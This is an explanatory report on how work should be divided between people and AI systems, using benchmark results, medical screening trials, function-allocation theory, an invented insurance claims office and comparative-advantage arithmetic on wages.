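The test in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows the unevenness well. It uses 240 finished freelance projects, mostly bought from the people who did them, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. AI agents received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and three evaluators voted on whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the freelancer's. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value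 benchmarks tell us*, two comparable benchmarks use tasks devised by experts, so this test is more realistic.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Successes were mostly in audio editing, logos, report writing and simple data graphics. A typical failure was an 8-second video for a client who had asked for 8 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent by mid-2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, compared with 17.9 percent for the version immediately before it and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to the table published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

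These percentages are always measured against a successful piece of human work, so people score 100 percent by definition, although real freelancers sometimes fail their clients. The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so it is more relevant to the invented claims office's written decisions than to its telephone calls.

OpenAI measures its agents on its own researchers' work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The averages cover a wide range:

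| Research work | Estimated success of agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The rows for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, which adds that work that looks finished can still need substantial correction.

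Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change can greatly alter the average success rate. Suppose a machine settles 90 percent of simple claims correctly and 50 percent of hard ones. If clerks send it equal numbers of each, it scores 70 percent. If they learn to send it four simple claims for every hard one, it scores 82 percent without having improved.

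It also matters whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's earlier report, covering January to July, had needed at least one human intervention, so those successes were joint results of people and machines.

### A test on the office's own work

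Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the basic method of choosing tasks that people regularly do at work, testing how well AI does them, and repeating the test at intervals. A fair comparison of people, the machine and both together takes a few more steps.

1. Draw cases at random from the real workload, including the awkward ones that staff would normally keep for themselves.
2. Decide beforehand what counts as a correct result and what each kind of error costs.
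3. Have staff decide the cases alone with their usual tools, run the machine alone on the same cases, and have other staff decide them with the machine, in exactly the arrangement the office intends to use.
4. Give the results to markers who do not know who produced them.
5. Record how long everything took, including checking and correcting.
6. Compare the results for each type of case as well as overall, and repeat the test when the machine changes.

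Marking decisions gets harder as machines get better. If senior clerks do the marking and the machine is better than they are, some of the errors they find will be their own. Checking decisions against later events is safer, where such events exist. Screening researchers count interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, and an insurer could count the refusals that a court reverses.

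The comparison also needs enough cases. With 200 claims in each arm, chance could easily produce a gap of three percentage points between equally good deciders, but with 1,000 it seldom would. The result for people working alone can go out of date, because staff may lose skill once they work with AI every day.

Retesting by type of case is worthwhile even when a supplier reports an improvement. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one mammography system. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 percent for the older version. Both versions gave that score to about 45 percent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

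### What happened when people and AI worked together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether people and AI together outperform either alone. It covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for people alone, AI alone and both together. There were 106 such experiments, with 370 measured effects.

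Each effect is expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the usual spread of results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Combination compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
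| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI helped people perform better, but on average an organisation would have done better using whichever of the two performed best alone. The loss from combining them occurred mainly where AI outperformed people, the case that matters most for this report.

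One set of experiments in the sample varied the task but kept the design, participant pool and AI accuracy the same. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's if they are good at the task, but not if they are bad at it. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

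These results predate most current models and vary greatly between experiments. The gain of people and machine together over people alone may also look larger than it is, because researchers seem more likely to publish such gains. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of that bias in the main comparison, of the combination with the better of the two alone.

### When an override helps

A capable reviewer can do harm by overriding the machine, as the invented claims office described earlier shows. Clerks there decide 92 percent of claims correctly on their own. Now that most telephone calls are on file, the machine decides 95 percent correctly, or 950 of the day's 1,000 claims. Each claim is either paid or refused, so reversing a correct decision makes it wrong and reversing a wrong one makes it right.

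A reviewer reads all 1,000 of the machine's decisions and overrides 80. This corrects 32 wrong decisions but changes 48 right ones to wrong, so the number of right decisions falls from 950 to 934, or 93.4 percent.

The machine was wrong in only 5 percent of all its decisions but in 40 percent of those this reviewer overrode, so the reviewer picked out errors eight times as well as chance. The overrides still lowered accuracy, because overriding a two-way decision helps only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden.

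The condition gets harder to meet as machines improve. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *s* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right decisions that the reviewer spoils. Accuracy changes by

*s*(1 − *a*) − *fa*,

which is positive only when *s*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). Our reviewer corrects 64 percent of the errors and spoils about 5 percent of the right decisions, a ratio of nearly 13. With a machine that is right 90 percent of the time, the ratio has to exceed 9, and the same reviewer would raise accuracy to almost 92 percent. At 95 percent accuracy it has to exceed 19, and at 99 percent it has to exceed 99. This may account for some of the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, though they did not test it in this form.

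The reviewer's task may also become harder because the errors that remain are less obvious. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick finds that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors. In June 2026, The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported something similar from a test on long office projects, where stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that only emerge from comparing several documents. If the remaining errors look like good work, *s* falls when a higher value is needed.

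The reviewer in the example also let 18 wrong decisions stand. Researchers call accepting wrong machine advice over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. The same person can do both, so telling people to be more sceptical of the machine may just replace one kind of error with the other. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews medical studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and one in which wrong advice misled even doctors with training in AI. Most of these studies are small or have weak designs, so they show that over-reliance happens but not how common it is in working hospitals.

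The claims office can do better by having the reviewer decide fewer cases. Suppose the machine flags the 50 claims it is least certain about, and the reviewer decides only those. The machine would have got 25 of them right, and the reviewer gets 35 right. The total number of correct decisions rises to 950 − 25 + 35 = 960, or 96 percent.

The person is less accurate than the machine over the whole workload but still improves the result. In general, this requires the person to be right more often than the machine would have been on the cases the person decides. That depends on the machine flagging the cases where it is less accurate. If it flagged 50 claims at random, it would have been right on 47 or 48 of them and a typical clerk on 46, so handing them over would slightly lower accuracy.

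### Changing the arrangement

The losses that Vaccaro and colleagues measured may therefore come from one way of combining people and AI. Experimenters usually fix the division of labour in advance, and in more than 95 percent of these systems they had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI beforehand. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the task this way helps.

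Later medical trials are more informative, starting with a disappointing one from 2024. Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent, those without it 74 percent, and the model alone 92 percent, in the figures that Sánchez reports. The doctors could consult the model however they liked, and they gained little of its advantage.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to recover it by changing how doctors and the AI worked together. They used the same kind of cases and a customised GPT-4 that gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's, and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. They randomly assigned 70 doctors either to see the AI's opinion first or to commit to their own answer first. Two physicians marked each answer without knowing whether it came from a doctor or the AI.

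Doctors scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second. The AI alone scored highest, at 87 percent in the paper's results and 90 percent in its abstract, though not significantly higher than either combination. When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, the part of their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

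The trial confirms that doctors do better with AI help than without it, but gives no sign that doctors and AI together beat the AI alone. A better exchange between doctor and AI appears to have reduced how far the pair scored below the AI alone, from 16 points to between 2 and 8. This comparison across two trials is rough, and the AI-alone score in the second is based on only 30 answers. The transcripts also suggested that when the doctor answered first, the AI's supposedly independent opinion leaned towards the doctor's, which would make the two opinions less useful as a check on each other.

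Screening trials changed how the work was divided. In Sweden's MASAI trial of almost 106,000 women, software scored each mammogram for risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk, with the software's findings to help them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

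According to Sánchez, radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and did 44 percent less reading. Interval cancers were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, so the lighter workload does not seem to have made radiologists miss more cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

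Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as an independent third reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any image the AI scored above a set risk threshold went to a conference of radiologists, even if neither of the first two had flagged it. This also did better than conventional reading. It guards against over-reliance at the first reading because the radiologists judge each image before they see the AI's answer.

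Neither study overturns the meta-analysis. In both, people working with the machine did better than people alone, which was also the usual result before 2023, and MASAI did not test the software deciding by itself. But the studies show that combining people and machines can bring large gains when the machine directs human attention instead of only advising on every case. For some tasks, a machine already works without a second reader. Sánchez cites a trial in which an autonomous system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease and met the American regulator's accuracy targets.

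### Rare errors and checking time

AI advice alone may save little time. *ESR Essentials* cites a study in which radiologists took 149 seconds per case with AI and 146 without. In the 2024 diagnosis trial, doctors with GPT-4 averaged 519 seconds and those without it averaged 565. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that this difference was not significant. MASAI saved so much reading because most images no longer needed a second radiologist.

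Where checking is quick, even a machine that usually fails can be worth trying first. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a project, while the median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours. At a success rate of 41 percent, a few minutes of checking would save a client with such a project nearly five hours of work on average, not counting the price of the AI. But the evaluators could compare the AI's work with the freelancer's finished version, which a client wouldn't have. The index's developers also tried AI judges in 2026, but these couldn't do the checking reliably and put one model's success rate at almost three times its true value.

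An average also treats all errors as equal. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping people in a process where AI is more accurate can make sense if they prevent rare and very expensive mistakes. Suppose an ordinary wrong decision costs the claims office £200, while wrongly refusing a house-fire claim costs £20,000 in compensation and legal fees. On the day in question, the machine makes one such mistake with high confidence, and a clerk who looks at the file will catch it. Staff time costs £30 an hour, and a clerk takes 15 minutes to decide a claim or 3 minutes to read through a machine's decision.

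| Invented arrangement | Right decisions | Cost of errors | Staff time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 920 | £16,000 | £7,500 | £23,500 |
| Machine alone | 950 | £29,800 | none | £29,800 |
| Staff review every decision | 934 | £13,200 | £1,500 | £14,700 |
| Staff decide the 50 flagged claims | 960 | £27,800 | £375 | £28,175 |
| The same, plus the ten largest refusals | 961 | £7,800 | £450 | £8,250 |

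Reviewing every claim lowers accuracy but costs half as much as using the machine alone, because the review catches the mistake on the fire claim. The ranking depends on how often such a mistake happens. If it happens less than about once every four days, using the machine alone becomes cheaper than a full review. A mistake that happens once in 10,000 claims has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000, so the office may have to estimate its frequency from old complaints and court cases.

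The case for the last arrangement depends much less on that estimate. Having a clerk decide the ten largest refusals costs £75 a day, or under £19,000 over 250 working days, so it pays for itself if it prevents one such mistake a year.

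## Dividing tasks between people and machines

A manager who has tested people, the machine and both together knows which does each task best. The manager still has to decide which should do it, because moving one task to a machine changes the tasks that stay with people. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, call this decision function allocation and have long been dissatisfied with their methods for making it. Beevis and Essens, in *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation*, report that between 1988 and 1991 a NATO group reviewed design techniques from several countries and judged those for function allocation the weakest.

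### Leftover allocation

Under leftover allocation, designers automate everything they can and give people the rest. Hardly anyone explicitly recommends this rule, but projects follow it by default whenever engineers decide what to build and someone else then finds staff for the remaining tasks.

The usual rationale is that machines are reliable and people make mistakes. SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a guide for aviation projects, cites estimates that human error causes 60 to 90 percent of major accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Aviation also gives the rule some support. Far fewer aircraft have flown into the ground since the US Congress made terrain warning systems compulsory in 1974, and airliners no longer need a navigator or a flight engineer.

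But the accident figures leave out the disasters that people prevented, such as when the crew of a crippled airliner landed it on the Hudson River in 2009. Bainbridge (1983) also pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that the usual approach leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, so automation can worsen the problems with human operators that designers hoped to remove. The rule also creates jobs that nobody designed. In the claims office, people might be left with illegible forms, suspected arson and furious callers, which have nothing in common except that the machine could not deal with them.

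*The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool* (Grote, Waefler and colleagues, 2002) makes the same criticism of assigning each task to whichever of the two, person or machine, does it more cheaply. It adds that this rule neglects costs that are hard to quantify, such as lost know-how. Better accounting could capture some of these costs, and a rule based on comparative advantage would also count what the person or machine could have produced instead. *Function allocation in complex systems* recommends dividing tasks in an explicit step early in the design, with future users taking part, which at least prevents the division from being made by default.

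### Fitts's list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. The table shortens the list's eleven statements. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them in full.

| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
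| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
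| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who follows the list literally automates what machines do better and leaves the rest to people. The list is easy to apply, and a 1997 review found that designers still used it more than any other technique. De Winter and Dodou defend it as a theory of which tasks engineers do automate, not as a guide to which they should. It describes practice fairly well, since routine work has usually been automated first while diagnosis and planning stayed with people.

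Fitts and his co-authors were more cautious about the list than many of its users. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might matter too. The human column has since shrunk. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) surveyed 249 engineering students and 2,948 people recruited online, who judged machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory, though the survey recorded opinions and didn't measure performance. The other three human entries, improvisation, induction and judgement, describe much of what people now use AI models for, so a designer can't assign them to people without a test.

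### Jordan's objection

In 1963 a critic named Jordan accepted the entries in Fitts's list as correct but argued that designers should treat people and machines as complementary instead of comparing them. To compare them, a designer has to describe the person in terms that also fit a machine, such as speed, accuracy and memory. Once the description is exact enough, an engineer can build a machine that does better, and the designer ends up trying to "design the man out of the system".

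Fitts had come close to this view a year earlier. He wrote that anyone who understood how a person performs a function should be able to build a machine that performs it at least as well, so any remaining human advantage meant only that psychologists did not yet understand how people perform that function. He called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

The objection explains why the human column of the Fitts list keeps shrinking, but it helps less with deciding which claims to give the machine. De Winter and Dodou criticise theories of complementarity for not showing whether to automate a given function and for being hard to disprove. Jordan also summed up people as flexible but inconsistent and machines as consistent but inflexible, which de Winter and Dodou recognise as a short version of the Fitts list. A modern language model does not fit that description of machines,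 since it can adapt to an unfamiliar request and can also answer the same question differently on two occasions.

*A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym* (Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues, 2002) made complementarity more specific by listing what people must do for machines. People keep machines aligned with the context, keep them stable when the world changes and repair the categories they use. A designer can check such items. In the claims office, for example, somebody has to tell the machine that a court has redefined "sudden damage", at least until the machine reads the rulings itself.

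### Levels and stages of automation

All these rules assign a whole task to either a person or a machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead use a scale of ten levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides and acts without involving anybody.

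The designer chooses a level separately for each of four stages of a task. The claims office might choose as follows.

| Stage | In the claims office | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Fetching the policy, photographs and past claims | High |
| Analysing it | Estimating the damage and the risk of fraud | High |
| Deciding | Paying or refusing | Middle: the machine suggests and a clerk approves |
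| Acting | Sending the money or explaining the refusal | High for payments, low for refusals |

The designer then judges the proposal mainly by how it affects the mental workload and situational awareness of the people involved, and by whether they grow complacent or lose skill. The designer next considers the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

The model distinguishes automating the gathering of evidence from automating the decision, which Fitts's list cannot do. But two designers who agree about every effect of automation can still choose different levels of it, because the model does not specify how much awareness is worth giving up for a given gain in speed. The scale of automation levels also implies that machines gain authority only as people lose it. Sheridan, who helped devise the scale in 1978, was later surprised by how seriously people took it.

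### How a transfer changes the remaining work

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) reject the question of who does what and instead ask how to make people and machines get along together. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Asking who does what assumes that a machine can take over one task from a person without changing anything else, a belief that the SafeTeam Consortium calls the "substitution myth". In practice, automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines.

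Suppose the claims office gives every pay-or-refuse decision to the machine and keeps its clerks to answer the telephone. This saves 250 hours of deciding a day, worth £7,500, before counting any work it adds. But clerks who used to explain their own decisions now have to read each file before they can explain the machine's. If 200 claimants a day ring about a refusal and each file takes 3 minutes to read, the reading adds 10 hours of work a day, which costs £300.

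The other, less obvious effect concerns the 100 claims a day that depend on a telephone call. Clerks have less reason to note what a caller said when they only answer calls and no longer decide the claims. If the facts from 40 of these calls never reach the file, the machine gets about 20 of those 40 claims right instead of 38, and the day's total of correct decisions falls from 950 to 932. At £200 an error, the 18 extra mistakes cost £3,600 a day, almost half the saving in wages. Leaving aside rare and very expensive errors, the office still gains from the transfer, but far less than it expected.

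De Winter and Dodou report two replies to Dekker and Woods. Lintern thought that nobody who wants to work with engineers can give up function allocation, and Sheridan pointed out that "cooperation" between people and machines still lacked a usable meaning. Both replies seem fair. Someone eventually has to write the software, and that settles who does what. Dekker and Woods's argument works better as a check on a proposed division. SafeTeam Consortium's procedure leaves room for such a check, since designers describe the existing tasks and how they interact, propose a division, and then look for the risks it creates.

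### KOMPASS as a procedure

*KOMPASS* (Grote, Ryser and colleagues, 2000) turned the idea of complementarity into a method for automated work systems. A design team organises the project, has experts analyse the existing system, discusses its approach to the new one and derives requirements from that. The method's criteria cover three levels.

| Level | Criteria | What the designer decides |
|---|---|---|
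| Work system | Complete tasks for the unit; independence from outside disturbances; means of regulation that match the need for it; people who can do several jobs; group autonomy; superiors who look after the group's boundaries | What the unit is responsible for, and which variances it can deal with itself |
| Individual task | Complete tasks; planning and decisions; communication; learning; variety; a clear view of the work flow; influence over working conditions; flexible timing | Which tasks together make up one person's job |
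| Person and machine | Process transparency; dynamic coupling; decision authority; flexibility | Who does each function, who can intervene and whether the division can change |

In the claims office, the team would start with the work system. It might find that a third of claims arrive without photographs because the online form does not ask for them, and that another department owns the form. The unit would then have to deal with a variance it could not prevent. A better machine would only request the missing photographs faster, so the team would first have control of the form transferred to the unit.

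Next the team designs individual jobs. One clerk could handle a flood claim from the first call to the payment, with the machine doing parts of the work, or ten clerks could each approve one step. KOMPASS favours keeping the claim with one clerk, because people develop competence and motivation through tasks that include planning and checking as well as carrying out the work.

The team then divides functions between the clerk and the machine. Process transparency means the clerk can follow what the machine is doing. Dynamic coupling means she can choose when, where and how to do a step, and how much attention to give it, so the machine does not set her pace. Decision authority determines who controls the information and who can start or stop an action. Flexibility means the division can change, for example when a storm triples the number of claims. The team might therefore require that the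 clerk be able to take over a flood claim at any point and see which facts the machine has used.

Černetič and Blatnik (2005), in *Human-Centred Collaborative System Supporting JIT Delivery in Manufacturing*, tried the method at Iskraemeco, a Slovenian maker of electricity meters with more than 2,000 employees. The company's software handled about 90 requests a day for components from 35 outside suppliers and eight internal ones. They weighted 19 criteria from 0 to 2, scored each from 1 to 5, and found that dividing tasks more flexibly between people and the software offered the most room for improvement. But the final scores came from an interview with the staff who developed and maintained the software, so the study was a poor test of a method meant to involve everyone affected. It also ended with the evaluation and did not test whether acting on the results would improve deliveries.

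### When the machine wins every row

If the machine does every cognitive task better than the best clerk, Fitts's list assigns all of this work to the machine. Leftover allocation does the same, except for tasks that stay with people for reasons other than ability, such as a signature that the law requires from a person. The cost rule may still leave people some work if machine time is scarce.

When machines match or exceed human cognitive performance, complementarity can't guide the division of tasks if it means that each side has its own strengths. KOMPASS rests partly on the idea of complementary strengths. Grote and colleagues describe people as creative solvers of ill-defined problems and expect people and machines together to achieve what neither could alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of the two performed worse on average than the better one alone, and a superior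 machine would make that expectation even harder to meet. The ten levels of automation don't determine how to divide tasks either, because every level remains available. A clerk's awareness of the situation affects the result only if she still has a task that uses it.

Dependencies between tasks still matter, however capable the machine is. Comparing people and machines one task at a time misses these dependencies, such as the link between a telephone call and a decision. In the hypothetical office, that link can outweigh the machine's advantage.

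| Invented arrangement | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Machine decides everything; clerks record every fact from the calls | 950 |
| Clerks decide the 100 claims that turn on a call; machine decides the other 900 | 947 |
| Machine decides everything; 40 facts from the calls go unrecorded | 932 |

Giving the machine the 100 telephone claims results in 15 fewer right decisions unless the office also gets the facts into the file, even though the machine decides better overall. Both the check that Dekker and Woods inspired and the KOMPASS criteria for the work system would reveal this problem. They would be just as useful if machines did both tasks, because facts can also go missing between two programs.

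The KOMPASS criteria for individual tasks and for control also remain relevant as long as the office employs anyone. They describe what a person's job should be like but don't specify how many such jobs there should be.

### When machines also regulate the work

Lists that allocate tasks between people and machines mostly cover execution, and people used to regulate the work. Malone's four roles show how this division changes when machines also regulate the work.

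| Role | Who executes | Who regulates | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A person, using the machine | People | A clerk searches the policy wording |
| Assistant | A person, with the machine doing parts of the task | People | The machine drafts a decision and points out a missing invoice |
| Peer | Both, each with their own cases | People set the limits, and the machine keeps its own cases on course | The machine settles claims up to £1,000 and passes the rest to clerks |
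| Manager | People, machines or both | The machine | The machine assigns claims, sets their order and checks the results |

An office can use one machine in several roles, perhaps as a peer for small claims and a tool for revising the rules. The role of manager differs from the others because a machine in that role divides the tasks. A literal reader of Fitts would assign that job, too, to whichever judges better, the person or the machine.

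This could work well on the day of a storm, when the machine could move clerks to the telephones before the queue builds up. But if the machine sets the order and the standard for deciding claims, a clerk who decides as many as before has still lost the regulation of her work, which the Lowlands school regards as her protection against strain. Counting who executes which task would not reveal this change.

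*Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes deciding how to divide tasks at several levels at once, because fully automating work at a lower level can augment people at a higher one. The office might let the machine decide every claim while its staff set the standard of proof and look for patterns in complaints. This makes sense as long as people can contribute at the higher level. If the machine is also better at setting standards, the case for keeping people there has to rest on accountability and welfare.

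### Dividing work with AI agents

An AI agent makes allocation harder because the designer no longer assigns each step. Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, think people normally can't supervise such an agent. They would instead have a person direct many small agents, called primitives, each simple enough to understand. One of the team, Toni Waefler, also helped develop KOMPASS.

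Their method begins with interviews and observation, from which designers draw a tree of goals, tasks and subtasks. Starting at the bottom, they rate each subtask low, medium or high on three criteria:

- **Clarity of purpose:** people can see at once what it is for.
- **Process transparency:** they can state what goes in and follow how the result comes about.
- **Granularity:** it is a self-contained step that combines with others without overloading the person in charge.

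If a subtask rates poorly, the designers rate the larger task it belongs to. In an example from railway traffic control, choosing the best way to reroute trains is a poor candidate because it combines several actions and trade-offs. Finding the trains due to cross a blocked section within a given period is a much better one. The controller sets the priorities and decides which agents to use. In the claims office, listing the clauses that apply to a burst pipe would probably rate well, but deciding the claim would not.

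Nobody has yet built or tested a system this way. The method also has a drawback that grows with the machine's ability, because the person still chooses the strategy even if one large agent would choose better. That drawback may be acceptable where somebody must be able to justify the result, but then the reason for using the method is accountability.

*Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler, 2025) comes from the same research project, which covers power grids, railways and air traffic. It attributes much of the poor performance of people working with AI to jobs in which a person merely accepts or rejects the AI's output. The paper describes high, medium and low quality for ten features of a job, including autonomy, variety and feedback. These descriptions are also untested, and following some of the high ones would worsen results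 when the machine is better than the person. For example, a job rates highest on problem-solving when the AI provides no solutions, so an office that followed this literally would withhold better answers from its clerks. The low descriptions are more useful here, because several of them describe jobs that nobody could do well.

### Signs of a bad division

A person who receives only the exceptions may lack the context to judge them. In the office's earlier test, clerks decided 35 of the 50 flagged claims correctly, and the machine would have got 25 right. But those clerks spent the rest of their day on ordinary claims. If the office gives all the ordinary claims to the machine and keeps five clerks for the exceptions, each clerk will see ten flagged claims a day and no ordinary ones, and may soon have little idea what a normal kitchen fire costs. If the clerks fall below 25 out of 50, the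 machine would do better on the exceptions too. Because the new division can lower the accuracy that justified it, the office has to measure that accuracy again after the change.

Other signs are visible without a test:

- **Approval without analysis.** A clerk sees a finished recommendation and two buttons. Hamouche and colleagues give a job their lowest rating for information processing when the output arrives complete and leaves little or nothing to interpret.
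- **People as connectors.** A clerk copies reference numbers from one program to another because nobody linked the two, and can't tell what happens to the claim afterwards.
- **Marginal remainders.** Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, warns against leaving people only such tasks. He wants a person's task to include preparation, planning, execution and control.
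- **Uncounted new work.** Herrmann also notes that handing a task to AI can create new subtasks for people. If clerks correct the machine's letters in time that the budget has already counted as saved, the division costs more than it appears to.
- **Responsibility without influence.** The machine fixes the order and timing of the work, and the clerk takes the blame for delays.
- **Stalled handovers.** The machine is waiting for a document, and the clerk assumes that it has already asked for one.

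A manager can find most of these by following twenty claims from the first call to the payment and writing down, at each step, who had which information and who could act on it.

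## Dividing tasks when the machine is better at all of them

Economists would question the rule of giving each task to whoever does it better, which leaves an office's clerks with no work once the machine is better at everything. Using the machine for one task means not using it for another, and if the office gives up enough that way, it can be better off giving one of the tasks to a clerk who is worse at both.

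### Comparative advantage

The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, illustrates the idea with the footballer Lionel Messi. Suppose Messi were also the world's fastest knitter. He should still leave knitting to others, because each hour of it would take an hour away from his football, which is more valuable than anything other knitters give up. Messi would have the absolute advantage at both activities, meaning that he is better at them. But other people would have the comparative advantage at knitting, meaning that they give up less of value to do it. Economists have long used this principle to explain why a country that is worse at making everything can still gain from trade.

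This version of the invented claims office uses new speeds, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and assumes that clerks and the machine do the work equally well.

| | Claims per hour | Calls per hour | Claims given up per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Clerk | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |

The machine is ten times as fast as the clerk at claims but only two and a half times as fast at calls. Suppose the office has one hour of the machine's time and one hour of the clerk's, and must make eight calls. If the clerk makes them, the machine settles 100 claims. If the machine makes them, it spends 24 minutes on the telephone and settles 60 claims in the remaining time, while the clerk settles 10, for a total of only 70.

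Without the clerk, the machine would make the calls and settle 60 claims. Her hour on the telephone therefore adds 40 claims. If each settled claim is worth £1, the office would pay her up to £40 for that hour.

### When machine hours are cheap

The £40 depends on the machine having claims to settle while the clerk is on the telephone. At this speed, it settles the office's 1,000 daily claims in ten hours. If it runs around the clock, it could handle 280 calls in the remaining 14 hours without delaying any claims. If the clerk takes those calls instead, she saves the office only the cost of running the machine.

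The same thing happens if the office can buy as many machine hours as it likes. At £2 an hour, a machine call costs 10p, so the clerk saves the office 80p by taking eight calls. She should still take calls, because settling ten claims instead would save only 20p. The division of tasks is as efficient as before, but she can't live on the wage.

In both cases her eight calls save 0.4 of a machine hour, so an hour of her work is worth 0.4 times as much to the office as a machine hour. The office pays £30 for an hour of staff time, which comparative advantage alone justifies only if a machine hour is worth at least £75.

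The forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people will still have work alongside machines at human level, just as less skilled people have jobs today because highly skilled people can't be in two places at once. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means machines that can do all the work people do.) But firms can copy machines, and the faster they can do so, the weaker this argument becomes. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that people could have a comparative advantage in some tasks and still earn too little to buy food. Susskind also distinguishes the claim that tasks will remain for people from the claim that those tasks will pay a living wage.

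Epoch AI argues from diminishing returns that if the supply of machine workers grows much faster than the supply of factories and railways, each extra worker adds less and wages fall. Faster innovation could offset this for many years. Once innovation slows, though, land and energy would still be scarce, and machines might use them more productively than people do. The essay puts the chance of wages below subsistence at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. These are one writer's guesses, but the possibility of wages that low follows from the same arithmetic as the 80p.

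### Restrepo on wages and the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, analyzes a whole economy. He assumes that machines will eventually be able to do all useful work, including physical and social work, with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work can stay at a fixed level. He lists customer support among the possible examples of supplementary work, so the office's telephone calls might qualify.

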